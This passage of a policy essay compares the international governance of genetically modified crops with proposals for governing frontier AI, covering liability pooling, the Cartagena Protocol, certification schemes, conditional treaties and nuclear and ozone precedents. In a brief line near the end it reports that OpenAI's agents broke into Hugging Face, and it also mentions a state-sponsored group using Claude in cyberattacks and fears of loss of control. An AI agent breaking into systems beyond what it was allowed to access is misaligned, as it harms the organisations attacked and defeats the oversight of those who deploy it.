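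Compulsory insurance could cover part of the gap, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect developers. But insurers depend on accidents happening independently. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 0.1% annual chance of losing $1 million. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If all the businesses use the same model and one flaw affects them together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. Several American insurers, including WR Berkley, sought permission in 2025 to exclude AI claims from some business policies.

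The nuclear industry deals with this by pooling liability. In the United States, each reactor site carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, all reactor operators contribute to a fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives each operator an interest in the others' safety. Even so, compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded ¥10 trillion, and the plant's owner needed government support to pay it.

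As another remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. In the last row, the developer escapes liability for $4.9 billion of expected harm. If a smaller warning accident had a 10% chance of happening, a $49 billion penalty would make up the difference. The developer could pay that, but courts in many countries refuse to enforce punitive awards from abroad, and some catastrophes might happen without a warning accident.

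The developer's home state could instead pay what the company cannot. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was negligent. When a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and eventually accepted C$3 million. Similar liability for AI would give a government a strong reason to insist on testing before release, but also a strong reason not to sign a treaty imposing it, especially if the government privately thought the danger was greater than its companies admitted.

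## Agreements that the leading producers do not join

A government that dislikes any part of a safety agreement, such as a liability rule, can stay out of it. The United States, Argentina and Canada, three of the largest growers of GM crops, never joined the Cartagena Protocol. Importing states have therefore had more than twenty years to learn what they can do without these countries' participation.

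### The ratification record

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) shows 173 parties in July. The Protocol needed ratification by any 50 states to enter into force, so exporters could not block it by declining to join. The table combines the Convention's records with 2019 crop areas from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology.

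| Exporter | GM crops, million hectares | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 71.5 | Never signed |
| Brazil | 52.8 | Party since 2004 |
| Argentina | 24.0 | Signed in 2000, never ratified |
| Canada | 12.5 | Signed in 2001, never ratified |
| Paraguay | 4.1 | Party since 2004 |
| South Africa | 2.7 | Party since 2003 |
| Uruguay | 1.2 | Party since 2012 |
| Australia | 0.6 | Never signed |
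| Chile | Under 0.1, mainly seed for export | Signed in 2000, never ratified |

The five non-parties in the table grew about 57% of the world's GM crops that year. Uruguay is the only former member of the Miami Group to have joined. Canada may reconsider, since it promises an analysis of "potential ratification" in its biodiversity strategy, according to *Target 17*, a compilation of national plans.

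Brazil shows that a large exporter can operate under the Protocol, although it joined before it had fully legalised GM crops in 2005. Membership also gave Brazil influence. Non-parties attend the Protocol's meetings as observers and cannot vote, whereas Brazil, as a party, could block stricter grain labels in 2005. Exporters may have gained more from Brazil's membership than they lost from the absence of the United States.

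### Article 24 and trade with non-parties

Article 24 of the Cartagena Protocol covers trade in living modified organisms between parties and countries that have not joined. This trade must be "consistent with the objective of this Protocol", which is to protect biodiversity. Parties must encourage non-parties to join and to share information. They may also make separate agreements with non-parties, as Mexico did in 2003 with the United States and Canada on documentation for grain shipments.

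NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, points out that a treaty cannot create duties for a state without its consent. The duty in Article 24 therefore falls only on the party. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste is much stricter, because it forbids trade with non-parties unless a separate agreement covers it. A similar rule for GM crops would have cut Japan and Mexico off from much of their maize supply, so importers had little reason to want one.

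Exporters in countries outside the Protocol must still obey the law of the country they sell to. An American company, for example, can't sell GM maize in Japan without approval under the law Japan passed in 2003 to carry out the Protocol, even if the grain won't be planted there. But the US government has no duty to notify Japan or to ensure that the company's information is accurate. The 2006 labelling decision also exempts trade with non-parties, so a Brazilian cargo can face stricter documentation rules than an American one, which gives exporting countries one reason to stay out of the Protocol.

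### Rejected shipments and delayed launches

The most expensive disputes arose when an exporting country approved a crop before a large importer did. The Swiss company Syngenta began selling Viptera maize to American farmers in 2011, before China had approved it for import. From November 2013 Chinese inspectors turned away more than a million tonnes of American maize, and China did not approve Viptera until December 2014. Farmers who had never planted Viptera sued because the loss of the Chinese market had lowered their prices, and Syngenta agreed to pay about $1.5 billion. Some traders suspected that China found the rejections convenient because it had large maize stocks at the time.

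Other companies delayed or dropped crops that importers had not accepted. Corteva held back the full American launch of its Enlist E3 soybeans until 2019, after China and the Philippines had approved imports. Monsanto gave up on a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004, when buyers in Japan and Europe threatened to stop buying any North American wheat.

Exporters can supply both buyers who accept GM crops and buyers who refuse them by running separate supply chains, but this adds cost. American farmers who grow non-GM soybeans for Japanese tofu keep their seed, fields and storage separate from GM crops, and buyers pay them a premium. Separation can also fail. In 2009 European laboratories found traces of a GM flax in Canadian shipments, eight years after Canada had withdrawn the variety, and sales of Canadian flax to Europe, its main market, collapsed.

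Little of this pressure came from the Protocol. China wrote its import rules in 2001, four years before it became a party, and the EU had required approvals since 1990. Both would probably have turned away unapproved grain without any treaty. The Protocol mattered more to states without such laws, because it gave them a procedure to copy, money to write legislation and a place to look up other governments' decisions. The United States and Canada voluntarily post some of their approvals there.

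The Cartagena Protocol could not slow the spread of GM crops, though that was never its stated aim. The world's GM crop area grew from 39.9 million hectares in 1999 to about 190 million in 2019. The Protocol also could not make exporting countries that had not joined share the cost of regulation, or prevent a WTO panel from setting it aside because the complainants were not members. Its members gained some control over GM imports but almost none over what American companies developed.

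### What outsiders need from the members

Importing states have leverage over an AI producer that has not joined an agreement only if they control something it wants, such as access to their markets. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could require AI agents to comply with certain standards before admitting them. That condition would not cover military systems, however. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that defence exemptions like the one in the EU's AI Act recur across the countries it covers.

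Several US allies also control essential parts of the chip supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands makes chipmaking machines, Japan supplies specialised chemicals, South Korea makes most of the fastest memory and Taiwan manufactures the chips. In theory these countries could stop frontier AI development within a few years, but ASML depends on an American-made light source and the other three countries rely on the United States for their defence. Since 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Supply controls therefore work better against China than against the United States, and China has already had to start building substitutes.

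A state that hosts data centres could make safety tests a condition of the operating permit. The United Arab Emirates, which agreed in 2025 to host a very large campus for American AI companies, might try this. But the companies could build elsewhere, and the US government decides whether the chips can be exported there. Data gives a state even less leverage, because developers have already copied most public data. A government could charge for unpublished archives in a language with little text online, or refuse to license them to a developer that will not share test results.

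Joint purchasing would suit small states best. The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines jointly for governments in Latin America and the Caribbean since the late 1970s, which gets small countries better terms than they could negotiate alone. Barbados and its neighbours could buy AI services for schools and hospitals in the same way, under a contract requiring outside testing and incident reports. The contract would bind a developer even if its government had signed no safety agreement. However, it would cover only the models these countries bought, and the developer could decline to bid.

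### Testing the Brussels effect on AI

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to regulate companies worldwide without a treaty. She gives five conditions for it: the market must be large, the regulator capable, and the rules strict; the rules must target people who can't escape them by moving, such as consumers rather than investors; and companies must find it impractical to make one product for Europe and another for everyone else. The effect is de facto when companies follow the EU rule everywhere and de jure when other governments copy the law.

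*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls the EU's privacy law the clearest example, with effects on company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. GM crops show why the last condition matters. American farmers kept growing GM maize and gave up most of their European sales, because they had other customers. Wheat growers, however, feared they could not keep GM and ordinary grain apart, so foreign buyers in effect decided whether Americans could plant GM wheat.

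AI companies can sometimes offer different products in different markets. Apple released its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 and on European iPhones about five months later, citing EU competition law for the delay. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, after a long delay over privacy, with fewer features than Americans had. When Meta released its Llama 4 models that April, it withheld the licence from individuals and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. In September 2025 Apple again delayed a feature in Europe, live translation through its earphones, and released it there about three months later. In these cases the companies did not change their products for the rest of the world.

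Safety work is harder to limit to one market, because a developer trains a model once. If it tests the model for dangerous abilities and protects the weights from theft to satisfy the EU, users everywhere benefit. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice but rejected the rest, which suggests that this part is relatively easy for developers to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the code, but they had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, so their signatures do not prove that the code changed their behaviour.

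The evidence for the de jure effect is somewhat better. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and, like the EU's, places extra duties on models trained with very large amounts of computing power and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. Vietnam's law also sorts systems by risk. These governments may have arrived at similar rules independently, and the Korean law is milder in several respects. The effect also depends on the EU's rules being strict, and the EU has proposed delaying some of them.

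On this evidence, the EU can obtain documents, tests and security measures from American developers, but it gets some products late as a result. It has not yet shown that it can block a model that both the developer and the US government want released. A country with a much smaller market would probably obtain less from developers and wait longer for products.

### Certifying countries

Under the certification system that Trager and colleagues propose, a company's access to markets would depend on whether its country was certified. An International AI Organization would set the minimum standards, and each government would supervise its own companies. A certified country might have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would check whether each country had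 the required law and enforced it. States without enough inspectors could ask it to monitor their firms.

Certified states could ban imports that rely on uncertified countries' AI and also refuse to export chips to those countries. In the stronger version, a state that does not write these restrictions into law loses its certificate. This addresses the free-rider problem that weakens most sanctions, because a government has to make a special effort to avoid enforcing the rules.

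Aviation gives the idea some support. US authorities can bar a country's airlines if its safety oversight falls short of international standards, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. In finance, Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with international rules against money laundering in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They concede that nobody knows how far money laundering itself has changed.

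The incentives depend heavily on who joins first. As an invented example, suppose a producer state's companies earn 200 a year abroad, and certification would cost them 60. Refusing certification becomes unprofitable once certified countries account for more than 30% of those earnings. If they account for 40%, their ban on uncertified AI costs the producer 80. But if their users get three times as much value from the AI as the companies earn, the certified countries lose 240 a year, and the producer can wait for them to lift the ban. If AI from certified suppliers could replace 90% of that value, their loss would fall to 24, and their threat to keep the ban would be believable.

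A group that includes the United States could therefore put great pressure on almost anyone else, while a group without it would mainly hurt itself until it had good substitutes. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow in turn.

Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the import ban, because a car looks the same whether or not engineers used an uncertified model to design it. The EU has the same problem with refined oil from GM soybeans, which contains no reliably detectable DNA, so it relies on paperwork from each supplier in the chain. A ban on AI services from uncertified countries would be easier to enforce than a ban on every product AI helped to make.

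Certification can also fail, commonly because the holder does not do what the certificate implies or because the programme does not achieve its goal (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021, *AI Certification*). The paper covers certificates for systems, people and organisations, but governments have at least as much reason to pass laws they do not enforce. Powerful governments may also escape the penalty. In 2016 the anti-money-laundering body found that the United States failed its standard on identifying the owners of companies, but did not add the country to its list of deficient countries. An AI organisation might be similarly reluctant to decertify its largest producer.

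### A treaty that waits for named states

A conditional treaty binds nobody until particular states have ratified it. This reassures states that are willing to join, rather than punishing those that stay out as certification does. Suppose a producer loses 10 by holding back and gains 15 only if its rival holds back too. If it commits first, it should expect a net gain only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to join. If the treaty takes effect only once both have ratified it, a producer that ratifies loses nothing if the rival refuses and gains a net 5 if the rival joins.

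The treaty banning nuclear tests used this design. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. India blocked consensus on the text, so Australia took it to the United Nations, where 158 states voted for it in September 1996 and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, although NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178 ratifications.

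The Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. This condition was meant to reassure each of them, but it also gave each one a veto and an excuse for staying out. Nine of the 44 had still not ratified in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the US failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

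The treaty was useful even though it had not entered into force. Its preparatory commission built a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions, which made tests harder to hide. From 1999 to 2025, only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon, though moratoria and public disapproval probably did more to prevent tests than the treaty did.

If the Cartagena Protocol had named the Miami Group's members as necessary parties, it would have no legal force today. A rule that requires parties to account for a set share of an activity is more flexible than one that names countries. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, so it could take effect without the United States. But without the United States it needed Russia, which ratified after the EU had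 agreed to support Russian entry into the WTO.

AI development may be too concentrated for triggers based on countries' shares to help much. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If a treaty required ratification by countries with 80% of computing power, the United States alone could block it. At 90%, either country could. It would be better to divide the obligations, so that incident reporting and shared testing could begin after 20 ratifications, while expensive limits on development would take effect only after both countries ratified. If that had not happened after five years, the other parties could decide whether to go ahead with any of the limits.

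### Two producers or everyone

The case for a narrow agreement is that few governments can slow frontier AI. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that the "brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and their host governments. Two states can also agree on intrusive checks that they would never allow 190 states to carry out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent, partly because of its detailed verification. But such treaties depend on the relationship between the two states. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in START's latest successor, accusing the United States of breaking it.

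Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty that would start with the United States and China and then expand. The two countries would form its executive council and draw in others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. If so, the two countries could start a pause on their own but would need others to join to sustain it.

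Other members could recommend amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Inspections of suspicious sites would also need the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own laboratories. Article 24 encourages outside states to join, but the draft also permits sabotage and even military strikes against anyone developing superintelligence. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, the institute behind the draft, says members need not enforce the ban on outsiders but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures". Many developing states would see this as two powers policing everyone else, and would have reason to hide data centres instead of declaring them.

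Broad membership gives the rules more legitimacy and brings in both the states that have chips and data centres and the states whose people are harmed. Negotiations among many states are usually slower, and the Cartagena Protocol took almost eight years from the decision to negotiate until it entered into force. But Trager and colleagues note that in 1944, 52 governments that largely agreed on what they wanted negotiated the founding treaty of international aviation in about a month.

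Free riding is a weaker objection to broad membership in an AI agreement than in a climate agreement. Most countries will never train a frontier model, so it matters little if they contribute nothing to restraint. Restraint matters in the perhaps twenty states that could host large amounts of computing power or are close to building such models. An agreement could verify these states' compliance closely and require little of the rest beyond incident reports.

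The two producers could then negotiate limits between themselves while a wider group ran the reporting system and decided when an incident justified an inspection. Neither producer would like giving that decision to others. But if they kept it, a country harmed by an American or Chinese model would need that producer's permission to investigate.

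## Where the comparison between GM crops and AI fails

Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, compared GM crops and AI directly in 2019. The abstract of his *Genetically Modified Organisms* describes an unnamed technology that most scientists and policy elites consider safe, but that some commentators fear could cause a planet-wide catastrophe. A reader at the time could have taken it for either one. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019), the introduction to the collection that includes his paper, Grotto drew his lessons for AI from the different outcomes in the United States and the EU.

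Companies offered much the same seeds on both sides of the Atlantic, so the seeds alone cannot explain why Europe refused them. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain, according to *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, an essay whose author has taken part in AI protests. Two of the events that set off this change, mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, did not involve GM food. But the British government had misled people about mad cow disease, and *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how many Britons then came to distrust any science linked to government or industry. Large retailers removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. *Introduction*, by Murphy and Levidow, describes the 1999 moratorium as politicians' attempt to regain control.

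Buyers outside Europe were also nervous about GM crops. China grew the first commercial one, a virus-resistant tobacco, in 1992. According to the Sentience Institute, China withdrew the crop a few years later, after American cigarette makers worried that their customers would reject it.

Public opinion on AI has followed part of this pattern. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023 and found that people had become less willing to accept AI. A boycott like the supermarkets' still looks unlikely, because GM food gave shoppers little except slightly lower prices, while many people find chatbots useful.

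Europe has stricter laws than the United States on AI, as it does on GM crops, but differences in public opinion do not explain the gap on AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, one of the highest shares among 25 countries. Material stakes explain the gap better, since most of the leading AI companies are American.

Early rules can also last a long time. LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance* lists the American and European GM rules as a case of backlash and path dependency, in which early decisions constrain later ones. Europe's rules lasted for decades, but the campaign group GMWatch reports that in December 2025 a majority of EU member states backed looser ones for plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing. *GMOs and the patenting of democracy*, from the campaign group Navdanya International, calls the EU's approval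 a blow to precaution. AI rules have been less durable so far. The European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act little more than a year after it came into force.

### Harm that crosses a closed border

A country that wants no GM crops in its fields can largely keep them out. The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* puts the American GM crop area at almost 600 times the EU's, which is smaller than Greater London. Europe does import GM commodities, but by choice. It was the world's largest importer of them until China overtook it, according to *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation* from ITIF, a think tank that favours biotechnology.

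An organisation can be attacked with an AI model that nobody in its country has bought. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world, and had broken into a few of them. Claude was not on sale in China, and import bans in the targets' countries would not have stopped the attackers.

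Other AI harms fall mainly on people in places that use the system, as when a hiring program rejects qualified women or a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Consent before import can work for these harms much as it does for GM seed. In the earlier example, refusing alone beat paying for restraint once refusal stopped roughly 45% of the harm. Refusal probably stops a smaller share of the harm from cyberattacks or a loss of control, but nobody has measured the real share, which would differ from country to country.

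Some scientists doubt that borders contain GM risks either. NECSI's *Response to review by Trevor Charles re precautionary principle* argues that planting GM organisms worldwide links distant ecosystems, so a failure in one could spread without limit. Thirty years of planting without such a failure is evidence against this view, but it cannot rule out a very rare event.

### Ships and files

A cargo of maize can weigh tens of thousands of tonnes and has to dock at a port, where inspectors can sample it and test for inserted DNA. An AI model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file that takes about 19 minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the sender encrypts it, a customs officer watching the network could not tell it from any other large file.

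Border controls never fully stopped the spread of GM crops. In the late 1990s, farmers in southern Brazil planted GM soybeans smuggled from Argentina, and in 2003 the government gave in and let them sell the harvest. But smuggled seed still had to grow in a field, where an inspector could find it months later, whereas a copied AI model may stay hidden on a private computer indefinitely.

The exporter's duty to disclose what it is sending therefore transfers to AI better than inspection on arrival does. A government can partly control access to online services by ordering internet providers to block them, but some users will get around the block.

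### Scientific opinion on the danger

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion in 2010, after 130 research projects over 25 years. In *A Risk-Based Approach to the Regulation of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, Kershen, Miller and Parrott, who want lighter regulation, call GM crops the most scrutinised foods in history. Reviewers without that aim also found the approved foods safe. These findings do not cover every future modification, or settle arguments about seed prices and weeds that have become resistant to weedkiller.

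No comparable body of evidence exists for frontier AI. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a joint statement. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that autumn, 38% to 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These researchers have no record of forecasting such events accurately, and some prominent colleagues, including Yann LeCun, think the fear is badly exaggerated.

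A large minority of AI researchers take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously, while few plant scientists expect one from approved GM crops. AI experts are still more optimistic than the public overall. Pew reported in 2025 that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to benefit the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. An earlier Pew survey found a similar gap on GM food, which 88% of scientists but only 37% of the public considered safe to eat.

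GM exporters could fairly complain that importers ignored the science. AI producers would find that argument harder to make while some of their own executives warn of extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes a rule on scientific uncertainty from European court cases, including a 2003 case about GM maize products in Italy, and applies it to AI. Under this rule, a government may restrict a product if studies are inconclusive but real harm to public health remains likely should the risk materialise, provided it does so objectively and without discrimination. The rule suits frontier AI better than it suited approved GM food, because the evidence on AI really is inconclusive.

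### Military rivalry

A European government that banned GM maize in the 1990s angered American exporters but did not weaken its own military. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* points out that GM crops had little geopolitical importance and that European governments could restrict them without an international treaty. By contrast, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) reports that armed forces worldwide are investing in AI at an increasing rate. This adds a military motive to the races described earlier.

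The term "arms race" goes too far, though. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a specific weapon.

Genetic engineering has also become more strategic since the Cartagena talks. Testbiotech (2026), an institute critical of GM crops, writes that the United States and China expect combining AI with genetic engineering to help decide which of them is militarily superior. It fears that governments will accept the risks of releasing modified organisms to gain that superiority. If the institute is right, future biosafety talks may resemble AI talks more than the Cartagena talks did.

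Importing states can set conditions for civilian AI products, as Europe did for GM food. But a producer that held back on GM crops risked mainly money, while one that holds back on AI may believe it is risking its security. The influence buyers had on what seed companies sold is therefore weak evidence that they could persuade the US or Chinese government to stop a military project.

### Months and years

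The GM crops farmers planted in 2003, when the Cartagena Protocol came into force, closely resembled those of 1996. The trade had grown enormously during the negotiations, but delegates were still arguing about the same kind of product. Even now, two traits, tolerance of weedkillers and resistance to insects, account for nearly all the area planted with GM crops.

AI negotiators would not have that advantage. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in March 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued for the almost eight years that the Protocol took, the tasks would become more than 10,000 times longer. Such an extrapolation is unreliable, but even a small fraction of that growth would make a treaty's list of dangerous capabilities obsolete before its parties first met.

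The Protocol was not unusually slow. LawAI notes that governments spent nearly 20 years negotiating a treaty on biodiversity in international waters. An AI agreement could save time by leaving details to later meetings, as the Protocol did, but countries could not wait six years for those details, as importers did for the labels on grain.

### Differences that make agreement easier

AI hardware is physically easier to control than GM seed. A farmer can grow more GM seed from a single sack, but chips do not reproduce, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Hatz describes proposals to control chips much as governments control the material for nuclear bombs. The large data centres that train frontier models also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

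A rule on training frontier AI models might need to reach only a dozen or so firms, whereas rules on GM grain had to reach seed companies, warehouses, shipping companies and millions of farmers. The two industries differ less in their number of developers, because GM seed production was also fairly concentrated. Monsanto, Syngenta and Aventis had about half the market in the late 1990s, according to *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*. Having fewer parties to reach makes AI training easier to regulate, but much of this advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights.

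AI accidents can also harm the countries that produce AI. Americans ate GM maize and mostly found nothing to fear, so their government saw a strict treaty as a burden it would bear for other people's worries. But Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, has its headquarters in New York. A government that fears another such breach has a selfish reason to want testing, even if it cares little about what happens in Kenya or Barbados.

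### Nuclear, climate and ozone agreements

| Comparison | What it explains better than GM crops | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Military rivalry, inspections and deliberate cheating | AI has many civilian uses, and private companies lead its development |
| Climate change | Harm to states that neither caused the problem nor bought the product | Nearly every economy produces emissions, but few states can build frontier AI |
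| Ozone layer | Few producers, shared exposure and rules that parties can tighten quickly | Manufacturers had substitutes for the banned chemicals |

The GM record cannot show how to catch a state that conceals a dangerous project, because no government had a military reason to hide GM crops. Nuclear agreements are more useful for studying cheating. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) also points to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed it. Inspections do not guarantee enforcement, however. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect facilities and report violations but cannot punish anyone, which leaves enforcement to the great powers.

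Wasil also notes that the bombing of Japan had made the nuclear danger plain before governments created the agency, while experts still disagree about how AI threats might unfold. Even then, governments did not agree at once on nuclear controls. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. One work Hatz reviews argues that the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable. American and Chinese leaders may likewise accept real limits only once they believe that each country could suffer from an accident in the other.

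The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent for speed. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. Its parties can also vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the vote binds every party without a new ratification. A similar rule would help an AI agreement keep up with new models. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas an AI developer that gives up a more capable model may have nothing comparable to sell.

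### The case against analogy

Some critics think that no earlier technology is similar enough to AI to be a useful comparison. The objections Hatz collects include that AI is broad, that it is hard to detect and that its development is uncertain. Parson and colleagues add that AI has no clear boundaries, may transform other fields of research, and often works in ways that even experts cannot explain. A treaty's definition of dangerous AI may therefore not cover the most dangerous system built a year later.

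People can also choose an analogy that suits their conclusion, such as GM food if they think fears of AI are exaggerated, or the atomic bomb if they don't. GM food is probably an unrepresentative example of precaution. LawAI cites a review of nearly 100 environmental cases which found that false alarms were rare and that fear of them had often delayed action despite adequate evidence.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful because the cases differ. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to learn why. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also defends historical comparison, using pesticides, building codes and seat belts as examples. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* concedes that no case matches perfectly but finds several more helpful when read together. This is a good defence of using analogies to raise questions,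 but it does not justify predicting that AI will turn out to be as safe as GM maize or as dangerous as plutonium.

American GM rules focused on the finished plant, while European rules applied because of the method used to produce it. On a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), the law professor Alta Charo said that biotechnology regulators focus on applications, and stressed the difference between a hazard, which could cause harm, and a risk, which also depends on exposure. Regulating by application suits an AI tool for reading X-rays, because a regulator knows who will use it and for what. But nobody can list the future uses of a downloadable frontier model before its release, so the rule would have to apply to the model itself.
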